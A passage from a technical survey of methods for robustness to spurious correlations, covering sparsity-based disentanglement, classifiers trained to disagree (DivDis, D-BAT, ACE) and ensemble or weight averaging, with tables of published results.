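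Training uses meta-learning to learn a representation on which new heads will work well. Each round takes a random batch of tasks, fits a head to one set of examples from each task under the penalty, and then updates the representation to reduce the heads' errors on a separate set. For a new task, the network keeps its representation and fits only a new head, which still requires some labelled examples of that task.

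Fumero and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised case, the factors can be recovered from unlimited data even when the representation has more coordinates than it needs. Unlike Lachapelle and colleagues, they assume that the factors are statistically independent. This is a serious restriction here, because a spurious correlation is a dependence between factors.

They tested the two penalties on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, with a six-coordinate representation for tasks that involved three factors. They scored separation with DCI disentanglement, which is highest, at 100, when each learned coordinate relates to only one factor:

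| Penalty | DCI score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8 |
| Sparsity only | 71.9 |
| Sparsity and sharing | 98.8 |
| Sparsity and too much sharing | 30.5 |

With sparsity alone, each task used the right factors, but the network split or duplicated some of them among several coordinates. On 3D Shapes, adding the sharing penalty raised the score from 67.0 to 95.9. Across 15 dSprites models with the penalty's strength, β, between 0 and 0.2, β had a correlation of 0.947 with the DCI score. Above about 0.25, the penalty forced unrelated tasks onto the same few features, which were then no longer well separated. The high correlation therefore holds only within a limited range of β, which may differ for other collections of tasks.

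Better separation did not always come with higher accuracy on familiar data. In another comparison on dSprites, the two penalties raised the DCI score from 16.6 to 69.9, while accuracy rose only from 94.4% to 95.8%. On 3D Shapes, the score roughly doubled and accuracy fell slightly.

The difference was clearer on new combinations of tasks. Fumero and colleagues trained networks on tasks that involved at most two factors, such as "there is a big object on the left", and then tested them on tasks that involved more:

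| Factors in the task | No penalties | Sparsity and sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2, as in training | 88.7% | 93.2% |
| 3 | 72.6% | 83.0% |
| 4 | 63.3% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 59.9% | 76.8% |

The penalties gave an advantage of 4.5 points on familiar kinds of task and 16.9 points on tasks with five factors. The test used a new question about the image but did not remove any combination of shape, size and position from the training images, so it is only indirect evidence about unseen groups.

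### Results on real distribution shifts

Fumero and colleagues then ran standard tests of robustness. For a fair comparison, they also fitted new heads to the representations from ordinary training.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Sparsity and sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 52.1% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments), worst group | 56.5% | 75.5% |
| Camelyon17 (tumour images), new hospital | 70.3% | 74.1% |
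| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches), new style | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| VLCS (photos from four collections), new collection | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| OfficeHome (objects in four styles), new style | 67.5% | 70.9% |

The largest gains are on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where every group occurs in training. On CivilComments, the method did better on the worst group than group DRO, which used group labels and reached 69%. On Waterbirds, the method's 73.0% is well below the 86.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

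The last four rows are closer to the problem of unseen groups, because the hospital, style or collection in the test never occurs in training. The method improved on ordinary training in all four, by 1.0 to 3.8 points, whereas the twenty methods that Yang and colleagues compared brought no improvement under attribute generalisation. On PACS, however, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 83.1% on sketches but fell from 88.1% to 86.7% on paintings. On VLCS, an older method called CORAL did slightly better overall.

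It is also uncertain whether separated features caused these gains. Fumero and colleagues cannot measure disentanglement on real images, and they say their proof's assumptions probably do not hold there. On Waterbirds, every task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only the sample of images changes, so the tasks are far from having the varied sets of factors that the theory requires. Their explanation is that the spurious correlation disappears from some samples because each has only 25 images. But only 5% of the birds appear on the wrong background, so a random sample of 25 would contain about one such bird on average, and background would still predict the label well in nearly every sample.

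### Sparse changes between related environments

Collecting labels for many different tasks is expensive. *Sparsity regularization via tree-structured environments for disentangled representations* (Layne, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a single label measured in many related settings, called environments. Its main example is predicting a trait of a cell from its gene activity. The environments there are cell types, arranged in a tree by how closely they are related.

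The label may depend on every factor, but Layne and colleagues assume that the weights of the factors change little from one branch of the tree to the next. The weights in environment e are

w_e = w₀ + (the sum of the changes δ along the path from the root to e),

and the training loss adds a penalty on the number of nonzero entries in all the δ's. The rotation example shows why this favours separated factors. If the weight of shape changes by 0.5 and the weight of colour stays the same, the change is (0.5, 0) in the separated representation. In the rotated one it is (0.35, 0.35), which has two nonzero entries.

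Layne and colleagues prove that this recovers the factors, up to order and scale, if each branch changes at most one weight and every factor's weight changes somewhere in the tree. The weights across environments, and the factors across the data, must also vary enough to span all the factors. Because the limit applies to each branch separately, two cell types far apart in the tree can still differ in all their weights. They concede that the limit of one change per branch will often fail in practice.

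In a simulation with five factors and a tree with 128 leaves, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.98 when each branch changed one weight. It was 0.52 when no weights changed, because the penalty had no changes to act on. Separation declined gradually as more weights changed per branch. The baseline did worse throughout, but it used a single head for all environments and so could not represent the changes. A fairer test of sparsity would have given the baseline separate heads without the penalty.

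Layne and colleagues also used real gene activity from 43 types of cell. They hid some of the genes, which served as the true factors, and used simulated traits as labels. Their method reached a correlation of 0.61 when one or two weights changed per branch, while the baseline fell to 0.31 with two changes. For cell types absent from training, they used the weights of the closest type in the tree. The error fell from 1.10 when the training environments all shared the same weights to 0.49 when one weight changed per branch.

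They attribute this improvement to better disentanglement, but disentanglement cannot fully explain it. When the weights for a new cell type are copied from a related type, a representation that linearly mixes the features makes exactly the same predictions as one that separates them, as long as the weights are mixed to match. Separation would matter more if the method had a few labelled cells of the new type and could use them to find the one weight that had changed.

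### Recent variants

Later work by Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, also uses variation to separate factors, but needs no task labels. It relies on sparsity in the differences between paired texts rather than across tasks. They take pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts and compute the difference between a language model's internal activity on the two. They then train a second, smaller model to describe each difference with as few concepts as possible. Their proof relies largely on the argument of Lachapelle and colleagues, with sets of changing concepts in place of sets of relevant factors. It assumes that the language model encodes concepts linearly and that, for any two concepts, some pair of texts differs in the first but not the second.

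Training on varied tasks can help a network represent the underlying factors even without a sparsity penalty. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) reports experiments in which sharing a network among tasks seemed to encourage disentanglement. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves that any optimal classifier for a suitable set of tasks must encode an estimate of the underlying factors. But an encoding can contain all the factors and still mix them across its coordinates, as happened with the L2 heads on 3D Shapes.

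Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, remove this freedom by dividing the layer before the heads into groups of units. In each group, only the most strongly activated unit outputs 1 and the rest output 0. For factors that come in categories, such as three shapes and ten colours, they prove that a network that solves enough varied tasks perfectly must devote one group to each factor and one unit to each category. This holds even if the tasks depend on all the factors at once. The proof requires at least as many tasks as there are categories in total and assumes that the groups match the factors in number and size.

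In practice the network did not always reach this solution. On images of coloured shapes it recovered all 29 categories in three of five runs, and 26 and 28 in the other two. Gutheil and colleagues added an L1 penalty on the heads for these images because separation was weaker without it. They also warn that with too many units per group, the network mixes factors again. This resembles the splitting and duplication that Fumero and colleagues saw with too many coordinates.

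Gutheil and colleagues also tested new classifiers on a combination of two factor values that was missing from the classifiers' training data. On artificial data, a classifier that used the separated representation reached an AUC of 0.987 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance) with only 100 examples. A classifier that used the original mixed inputs reached 0.917 with 4,400 examples. The network that produced the separated representation had trained earlier on inputs whose factors varied independently, so it had probably seen the combination that was new to the classifier.

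## The case for training classifiers that disagree

Separating features through sparsity requires labels for many varied tasks. Often there is only one task, and shape and colour may predict its labels equally well. Supporters of diversification argue that the learner should then find both a shape classifier and a colour classifier, and that someone should choose between them later, once there is evidence about which works.

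This situation is usually called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports evidence of it in every application examined, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records.

### Why postpone the choice

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, start from the set of all classifiers whose average loss L on the training distribution is at most some small number ε:

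F^ε = {f : L(f) ≤ ε}.

Any two members of this set give nearly the same answers on data like the training data, so testing on such data can't distinguish them. Ordinary training returns a single member, and simplicity bias largely determines which one. Lee and colleagues argue that a learner with no reason to prefer one member should keep as wide a range of them as it can.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, point out that the information needed to choose among the classifiers can be supplied after training. Many earlier methods require it during training, for example as a record of which environment each example came from.

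One labelled blue square is enough to choose between a trained shape classifier and a trained colour classifier. Adding that square to a training set of thousands of red squares and blue circles might not be enough to make a network learn shape, because the network could memorise the square and go on using colour.

Training several classifiers only helps if one of them uses the core feature. Independently trained networks rarely include one that does, because they tend to rely on the same simple feature, as Shah and colleagues found. The three original methods therefore penalise classifiers for being similar. Teney and colleagues' method compares how classifiers respond to small changes in the input, while the other two compare predictions on unlabelled data.

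### Comparing responses to the input

The gradient of a classifier's score lists how fast the score changes as each input coordinate changes. For two classifiers gᵢ and gⱼ and an input h, Teney and colleagues measure similarity with the dot product of the gradients,

δᵢⱼ(h) = ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h),

where each gradient is that of the classifier's highest class score. They train all the classifiers together to minimise

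Σᵢ (loss of classifier i on the labels) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σₖ δᵢⱼ(hₖ),

where the hₖ are the training inputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The inputs can be raw pixels or the output of a shared network.

Suppose the inputs are s, which is 1 for a square, and c, which is 1 for red. A shape classifier with the score s has the gradient (1, 0), and a colour classifier with the score c has the gradient (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. Two colour classifiers have a similarity of 1. The rules "square or red" and "square and red" can both use the score (s + c)/2 with different cut-offs, which gives them a similarity of ½. Of these three pairs, the shape and colour pair therefore has the lowest penalty.

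The penalty acts on how the classifiers' answers change as an input moves away from the training examples, which the labels leave open. The labels fix only the answers on red squares and blue circles. Because the penalty uses just the training inputs, the method needs no data from the new distribution.

The penalty is easier to evade with real images. Two classifiers can use different pixels of the same digit, which makes their gradients perpendicular even though both rely on the digit. The supplement to *Evading the Simplicity Bias* reports that when models were trained one after another, each new model used another pixel of the same digit. Training them all in parallel worked better.

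The main test used collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. All four images predicted the label perfectly in training. Each of four test sets kept one image predictive and randomised the other three. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in the collection on each test set, where chance is 50%. For the last row, Teney and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the four images, on collages in which only that image predicted the label.

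| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8, with penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96, with penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained on one predictive part | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 models trained without the penalty used only the digit, even though they started from different random points. Adding the penalty produced a collection that included models using each of the other parts, although the photograph remained hard to learn.

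The gains on ordinary photographs were smaller. One dataset shows people doing six activities, with each activity in its usual setting in the training images and in unusual settings in the test images. The best of 64 models reached 67.1% accuracy with the diversity penalty and 64.9% without it. Accuracy was 67.0% with each of two existing penalties that do not compare models, so diversity may not be the main reason for the improvement. On PACS, the best model's average accuracy on new styles rose from 82.9% to 84.2% with the diversity penalty.

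Teney and colleagues picked the best model by its test accuracy, so these figures are upper limits on what a real selection procedure could achieve. They also tested the model that was best on paintings on a second dataset, VLCS, where it detected horses and people in photographs better than the best model trained without the penalty (AUC 0.797 versus 0.746).

### Comparing predictions on unlabelled data

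A more direct way to make classifiers differ is to train them to give different answers on the objects that matter. This requires unlabelled examples of those objects, which Lee and colleagues use in a method called DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate"). It trains several heads on one shared network, so an extra head adds little computation. Every head learns the training labels, and a penalty pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data towards statistical independence.

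The penalty is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other:

I(i, j) = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b))].

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled examples on which head i predicts a and head j predicts b, and pᵢ(a) and pⱼ(b) are the shares for each head separately.

Suppose the unlabelled data contain red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in equal numbers. Two colour heads both output 1 on half the objects and 0 on the other half. Each half contributes ½ log(½ / ¼) to their mutual information, for a total of log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A colour head and a shape head produce each of the four pairs of outputs on a quarter of the objects. Every term is ¼ log(¼ / ¼), so their mutual information is 0. Training to minimise mutual information therefore pushes one of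 two colour heads to use shape instead.

A head could also make its predictions independent of the others by giving every unlabelled example the same answer. This is possible if the unlabelled images differ from the training images in some way that the network can detect. DivDis therefore has an optional second penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a head's mix of answers and an expected mix p(y):

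R(i) = Σ_a pᵢ(a) log [pᵢ(a) / p(y = a)].

With an expected mix of half and half, a head that always answers 1 has a penalty of 0.69, while the shape and colour heads have none. The full loss is

Σᵢ (loss of head i on the labels) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(i, j) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(i).

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, reward disagreement itself. Their method, D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training), trains a first model h₁ in the ordinary way. It then trains a second model h₂ to fit the same labels, with an added penalty on each unlabelled example x:

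A(x) = −log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to label 0 for x, and so on. The sum in brackets is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its answer independently from its own probabilities. If both give a red circle a 90% chance of being labelled 1, the penalty is −log 0.18, or about 1.71. If the second model lowers its figure to 10%, the penalty falls to about 0.20. A weight α balances this penalty against the loss on the labels, and any further models must disagree with all the earlier ones.

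D-BAT is based on a worst-case argument. The true rule fits the training data, so the first model's error on new data cannot exceed its largest disagreement there with any rule that fits the training data. A second model trained to fit the same training data but disagree with the first as much as possible on new data comes close to that worst-case rule. A learner with both models is less likely to be far from the true rule.

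Pagliardini and colleagues also prove a small theorem about two yes-or-no features, such as colour and shape, that match the label equally well in training. If the first model uses only colour, and the unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from training in equal numbers, the best second model uses only shape. For example, four rules fit a training set of red squares labelled 1 and blue circles labelled 0. The colour rule outputs 0 for a blue square and 1 for a red circle, and only the shape rule gives the opposite output for both.

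Training the models in sequence matters here. If both could change, "square or red" and "square and red" would satisfy D-BAT's penalty as well as colour and shape do, since they also disagree on every blue square and red circle. Fixing the first model on colour rules out that pair. Pagliardini and colleagues chose sequential training because training the two models together was unstable. Teney and colleagues found the opposite, but their penalty compares gradients, so a second model can satisfy it by using another part of the digit. D-BAT's penalty compares answers, so it would still penalise a second digit classifier for agreeing with the first.

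The two groups disagree about which measure is right. Lee and colleagues object to rewarding disagreement alone, because a head that reverses another head's answers on the unlabelled data disagrees with it completely and still uses the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that mutual information treats exact opposites as identical, even when they are the classifiers one wants. The squares and circles show that the outcome depends on the unlabelled data:

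| Pair of heads | Mutual information, all four kinds of object equally common | Mutual information, only blue squares and red circles | Disagreement on blue squares and red circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour and colour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |
| colour and shape | 0 | 0.69 | 100% |
| "square or red" and "square and red" | 0.08 | 0 | 100% |

When all four kinds of object are equally common, mutual information favours the colour and shape pair. When the unlabelled data contain only the mismatched objects, it does not distinguish that pair from two colour heads, and it favours heads that give every object the same answer. The penalty on each head's mix of answers then has to rule out these constant heads.

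### When the spurious feature predicts every training label

Lee and colleagues removed the mismatched groups from several standard datasets, so that the spurious attribute predicted every training label. For Waterbirds, this left only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The unlabelled data still contained all the groups. Besides Waterbirds, they used four pairs of facial attributes from CelebA and a dataset called MultiNLI. The task there is to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "never". The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the spurious attribute in brackets:

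| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, mouth open (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, attractive (smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA, wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA, heavy makeup (big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI (negation) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did much better on most of these tasks but did worse than ordinary training on the wavy hair task. The comparison also favours DivDis, because it had unlabelled examples of the missing groups and 16 labels for choosing a head, while the other two methods had neither.

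On Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues also trained two networks independently and used labels to choose between them. Worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%, so choosing between networks does not alone explain DivDis's 82.4%. They also tested two other ways of using labelled examples from the new distribution, which were adding them to the ordinary training set and using them to retrain a network's last layer. DivDis did better with 4 of these labels than either method did with 128.

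The groups missing from the labelled training data therefore still appeared in the unlabelled data. DivDis had plenty of unlabelled pictures of waterbirds on land, for example. It is realistic to assume that such pictures are available when someone can collect data from the place where the classifier will be used, but not when a combination first appears after training.

Pagliardini and colleagues used three datasets to test how closely the unlabelled data must resemble the test data. The first contains handwritten digits, with a different colour for each digit in training. The second pairs a digit with an item of clothing, and the third pairs a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, much like the images of Shah and colleagues. In all three test sets, the simpler feature is random and the label follows the harder one.

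| Training images | Ordinary training → D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | Ordinary training → D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
| Digit and photograph | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |

For the last column, the unlabelled images showed classes that were not in the task, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks. The coloured-digit task in that column also had five digits instead of ten, so its baseline differs. D-BAT still worked well on digits and clothing, but lost most of its gain on photographs.

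DivDis reached a little over 75% accuracy on its own version of the digit-and-photograph task. Both results are far above chance but well below the 95.4% that one of Shah and colleagues' networks reached with photographs alone, although the networks and training differed. Discouraging a classifier from using the digit therefore does not ensure that it learns to use the photograph fully.

Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on the four-part collages. With four heads, it reached 75.1% on the house number and 66.1% on clothing, but only 53.4% on the photograph. Teney and colleagues' method did better on the photograph, reaching 58.4% with 16 separate models. When its models shared all but their last layer, as the DivDis heads do, it found nothing beyond the digit. In Lee and colleagues' implementation, it also failed on larger versions of the images. According to *Unraveling the Key Components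 of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), which tests DivDis and D-BAT independently, methods that compare predictions outperform those that compare responses to the input by a large margin. The methods that compare predictions also have more information, since they see unlabelled data in which the features do not always occur together.

### Results on less extreme shifts

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with *Just Train Twice*, a method that gives extra weight to examples an earlier model got wrong. DivDis had higher worst-group accuracy when both methods were tuned on average accuracy, but lower when they were tuned with group labels. On the usual version of Waterbirds, which leaves the mismatched birds in the training data, DivDis reached 81.0% and *Just Train Twice* 62.5% when tuned on average accuracy. With group labels, they reached 85.6% and 86.7%. On CelebA, DivDis got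 55.0% either way, while *Just Train Twice* got 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy and 81.1% with group labels.

Both methods did well on Camelyon17, the test with tumour images from a new hospital. With unlabelled images from a third hospital, DivDis reached 90.4% and D-BAT 88.8%. D-BAT reached 93.1% when the unlabelled images came from the test hospital, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training. These gains are larger than the 3.8 points that Fumero and colleagues got from sparsity and sharing, though their method used no unlabelled images.

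In other experiments, the improvements were slight. D-BAT raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.0% to 88.7%, and on OfficeHome it made no clear difference to the best single model. Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition had already been treated with a drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. For patients without one, DivDis raised the AUC only from 0.717 to 0.737.

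The weight α on D-BAT's disagreement penalty ranged from 1 to one millionth across the experiments. Large networks needed small values because they can learn to tell the unlabelled images from the training images and disagree on that basis alone. The second model can then keep the penalty low while still using the first model's feature on the training data. Pagliardini and colleagues name this as a limitation. Too strong a penalty can also force the second model to give wrong answers on examples that the first model gets right.

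### Choosing a head

After training, DivDis has two or more heads that fit the training labels about equally well. Lee and colleagues ask a person to label the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most. For each example x they add up the differences between the heads' predictions,

Σ_{i≠j} |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|,

and take the examples with the highest totals. They then keep the head with the most correct answers on those examples. In the example of squares and circles, the person would label blue squares and red circles, because a label for a red square could not tell the heads apart.

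Most experiments used 16 labels. On the digit-and-photograph images, one label was enough to find the better head. Labelling examples at random also worked but took up to 32 labels, because the heads agreed on many of those examples.

For random labels, Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number needed. Suppose there are N heads and the best has an error rate lower than the next best by Δ. The number of labels that is enough to pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ is

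m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ².

If the shape head is perfect and the colour head is wrong on half of the objects, Δ is 0.5. With δ at 0.05, the formula gives 36 labels. This is cautious, because five random labels would be enough. The chance that none of them is a blue square or a red circle is 1 in 32. If two heads differ in error by only 0.1, the formula gives 877 labels. The number of heads matters much less, since it enters the formula only through a logarithm.

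Needing these labels is a drawback, but Lee and colleagues point out that earlier methods also use labelled data from the new distribution to tune their settings. Another way to choose a head is to inspect what each one responds to. On the digit-and-photograph images, Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions that influence a prediction, showed one head responding to the digit and the other to the photograph. A person who knows that the photograph matters can then choose that head without new labels. This still requires outside knowledge, and it is harder when the core and spurious features occupy the same part of an image, as shape and colour do.

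Without labels or knowledge of this kind, choosing a head is guesswork. With one shape head and one colour head, a random choice is equally likely to get every blue square and red circle right or every one wrong. Averaging the heads avoids the choice but produces a tie on those objects, at least when the two heads are equally confident.

The disagreement can still be a sign that an answer is doubtful. Pagliardini and colleagues trained sets of four networks on five classes of photograph and tested them on images from a different collection. Ordinary sets often gave their answer a probability above 90%, while sets trained with D-BAT mostly gave probabilities below 70%. Accuracy on the five training classes was 91.2% with D-BAT and 92% for ordinary sets. A system could refer doubtful cases to a person, whose answers would also provide the labels needed to choose a head.

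### What later methods kept

The idea of learning several rules and choosing between them later has lasted better than the original losses. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) still train the heads to disagree on unlabelled data and use a few labels to choose between them, but they change how much the heads must disagree. They show that DivDis works best when the two features disagree on half of the unlabelled examples, and D-BAT when they disagree on all of them. Suppose only 10% of the unlabelled objects are blue squares and red circles, split evenly, and the rest are split evenly between red squares and blue circles. A perfect shape head and a perfect colour head then have a mutual information of 0.37, so DivDis penalises this correct pair and pushes the heads to disagree on more objects than they should.

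Their method, ACE, lets the user set a minimum share of unlabelled examples on which the heads should disagree. It trains them to disagree confidently only on the examples where they are already most likely to disagree. On the usual version of Waterbirds, with the minimum at 50%, the bird head reached 70.9% on the worst group, compared with 67.7% for DivDis in the same experiment. The other head reached 90.7% on the background, compared with 72.9% for its DivDis counterpart. With the minimum at 10%, worst-group accuracy fell to 53.9%. Daniels and colleagues suggest choosing the minimum by watching when the loss on held-out data rises. This needs no labels from the new distribution, but they call their threshold somewhat ad hoc. They also concede that heads can still learn to disagree based on unrelated features.

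Collecting suitable unlabelled data is difficult for a dataset as broad as ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) instead apply D-BAT's loss to the training examples that are hardest for the models, in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. When they applied the original D-BAT and DivDis losses to separate unlabelled images, five models gave an average of only 1.04 different answers to each slightly corrupted photograph. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) also searches for different features, but then distils what the models have found into one model, which removes the need to choose among them.

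*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) keeps the multiple heads and the few labels but drops the penalty for similarity. Each head has its own fixed random component, which keeps the heads somewhat different. The method weights the heads instead of picking one. Head k gets a weight proportional to exp(−Lₖ), where Lₖ is the number of mistakes it makes on the labelled examples. With two heads, if one makes no mistakes on five examples and the other makes three, their weights are about 0.95 and 0.05.

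Reweighting the heads worked well for adapting models of human preferences to particular users. On four datasets with real distribution shifts, including CivilComments and wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it did no better than giving every head the same weight. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that no head or combination of heads had learned what the new data required.

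## The case for combining classifiers that rely on different features

Averaging the heads' predictions avoids having to choose one head, but a shape classifier and a colour classifier then tie on blue squares. With more classifiers, it may be unnecessary to find the core feature, because classifiers that rely on different spurious features make different mistakes, which can cancel out.

### When a vote helps

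Suppose three classifiers vote on whether an object has label 1 or label 0, and each is wrong with probability q. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³,

where the first term covers exactly two errors and the second covers three.

| Three classifiers | Vote fails with probability |
|---|---|
| Each fails independently with probability 0.3 | 0.216 |
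| All share one spurious feature, which fails with probability 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Each fails independently with probability 0.6 | 0.648 |
| Two fail independently with probability 0.3, and the third uses the core feature and never fails | 0.09 |

Voting helps if q is below one half and does harm if q is above it. Classifiers that share a feature all fail on the same objects, so their vote is no more accurate than one classifier alone. In the last row, the vote beats both flawed classifiers but does worse than the core classifier, so it is better to use the core classifier alone if it can be identified.

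These probabilities are averages over all objects, so they can be high even when the vote always fails on some group. Suppose the three classifiers use colour, size and background, and each cue is misleading for 30% of objects, independently of the others. Voting raises average accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, but every object with two or three misleading cues gets the wrong answer, so worst-group accuracy is zero. Real ensembles (sets of models whose predictions are combined) also help some groups more than others. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) links this to the models' predictions differing more for some groups than for others.

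### How two wrong models can make a right average

Averaging classifiers' scores can give the right answer in cases where voting cannot. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three kinds of animal. In training, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. The test image shows a brown dog on grass.

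| Scores for the brown dog on grass | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model that uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Neither model would vote for "dog", but it is the second choice of both, and it wins on average.

Lin and colleagues noticed the effect in an existing method called WiSE-FT. It starts from CLIP, a network that learned from images and their captions, and trains a copy further on ImageNet. It then averages the weights of the original and the copy. On five test sets that differ from ImageNet in style or difficulty, the averaged network correctly classified many images that both the original and the copy got wrong. It was wrong when both were right on only about 0.5% of images.

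To explain this, Lin and colleagues analyse models that add up evidence from several core and several spurious features. There are three classes, and in training every spurious feature matches the label. In new data, each spurious feature keeps its usual link to a class with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it takes a value typical of one of the three classes, chosen at random.

If p is 0.9, each spurious feature favours any particular wrong class with probability 0.3. In a model with two core and three spurious features, a wrong class wins outright only if all three spurious features favour it, which has a probability of 2 × 0.3³, or 5.4%. If two favour one wrong class and the third favours the other, the right class ties with the one favoured by two features, and random noise decides the answer. This has a probability of 16.2%. The expected error is therefore 5.4% plus half of 16.2%, or 13.5%.

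If we average this model with a second one that uses two other core features and three other spurious ones, a wrong class needs the support of at least five of the six spurious features to win outright, and the expected error falls to 2.7%. This agrees with simulations by Lin and colleagues, in which accuracy was 86.6% for each model and 97.4% for the average.

For a model with n_v core features and n_s spurious ones, expected accuracy increases with

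t = [(1 − p)n_s + n_v] / √n_s.

Averaging two models of the same kind that share no features multiplies t by √2, because the evidence for the right class doubles while the random errors partly cancel and grow only by a factor of √2. But averaging with a poor model can lower t. When p is 0.9, a model with 5 core and 20 spurious features has a t of 1.57. Averaging it with a model that has 20 other spurious features and no core ones reduces t to 1.42.

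The argument depends on the spurious features failing independently. If every animal in the new data has brown fur and stands on sand, background and fur both favour "camel", and averaging the two models does not help. Lin and colleagues measure expected accuracy over many possible shifts because they consider the usual worst-case analysis too pessimistic. In the worst case, an average that relies on spurious features can still fail.

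They tested the theory on handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch matched the digit. In the test images, each patch took a random colour with probability p. For comparison, they made a second dataset in which all 32 patches had the same colour and so amounted to a single spurious feature. The table shows test accuracy:

| p | 32 features: 1 network | 2 networks | 16 networks | One feature: 1 network | 16 networks |
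|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.7% | 78.9% | 86.8% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| 0.8 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 64.9% | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| 0.9 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 34.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

Lin and colleagues varied only the networks' random starting points and added no penalty for similarity, yet each network came to rely on a different set of patches. When Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks on collages without a penalty, all of them used the digit. The results probably differ because the coloured patches are all equally easy to learn, so chance decides which ones a network uses, whereas the digit was the easiest part of the collage to learn. An ordinary ensemble can therefore cancel errors that come from many equally easy features, but not errors from a single feature that all its networks use.

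A single network may also fail to learn some useful features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* cites a 2023 result by Zhang and Bottou in which an ensemble of small networks performed about as well as one larger network on familiar data, but much better on new distributions.

### Overconfident members

Averaging works poorly if one model's scores are much larger than the other's. In the dog example, suppose the model that uses fur triples all its scores, giving 1.2 to "dog" and 1.8 to "camel". The averages are then 0.8 for "dog", 0.3 for "cow" and 0.9 for "camel", so the combined classifier wrongly chooses "camel". This happens whenever the fur model's scores are multiplied by more than two.

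Lin and colleagues found this problem in WiSE-FT. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard networks tend to misclassify, the copy of CLIP trained further on ImageNet was right only 37% of the time, while its average confidence was above 70%. Their remedy, balanced averaging (BANG), adds label smoothing and Mixup to the further training, then averages the weights as before. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to a figure such as 80% and spreads the rest over the other classes. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels.

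| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| Copy trained further on ImageNet | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| Copy trained with label smoothing and Mixup | 82.9% | 56.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| BANG | 81.6% | 64.9% |

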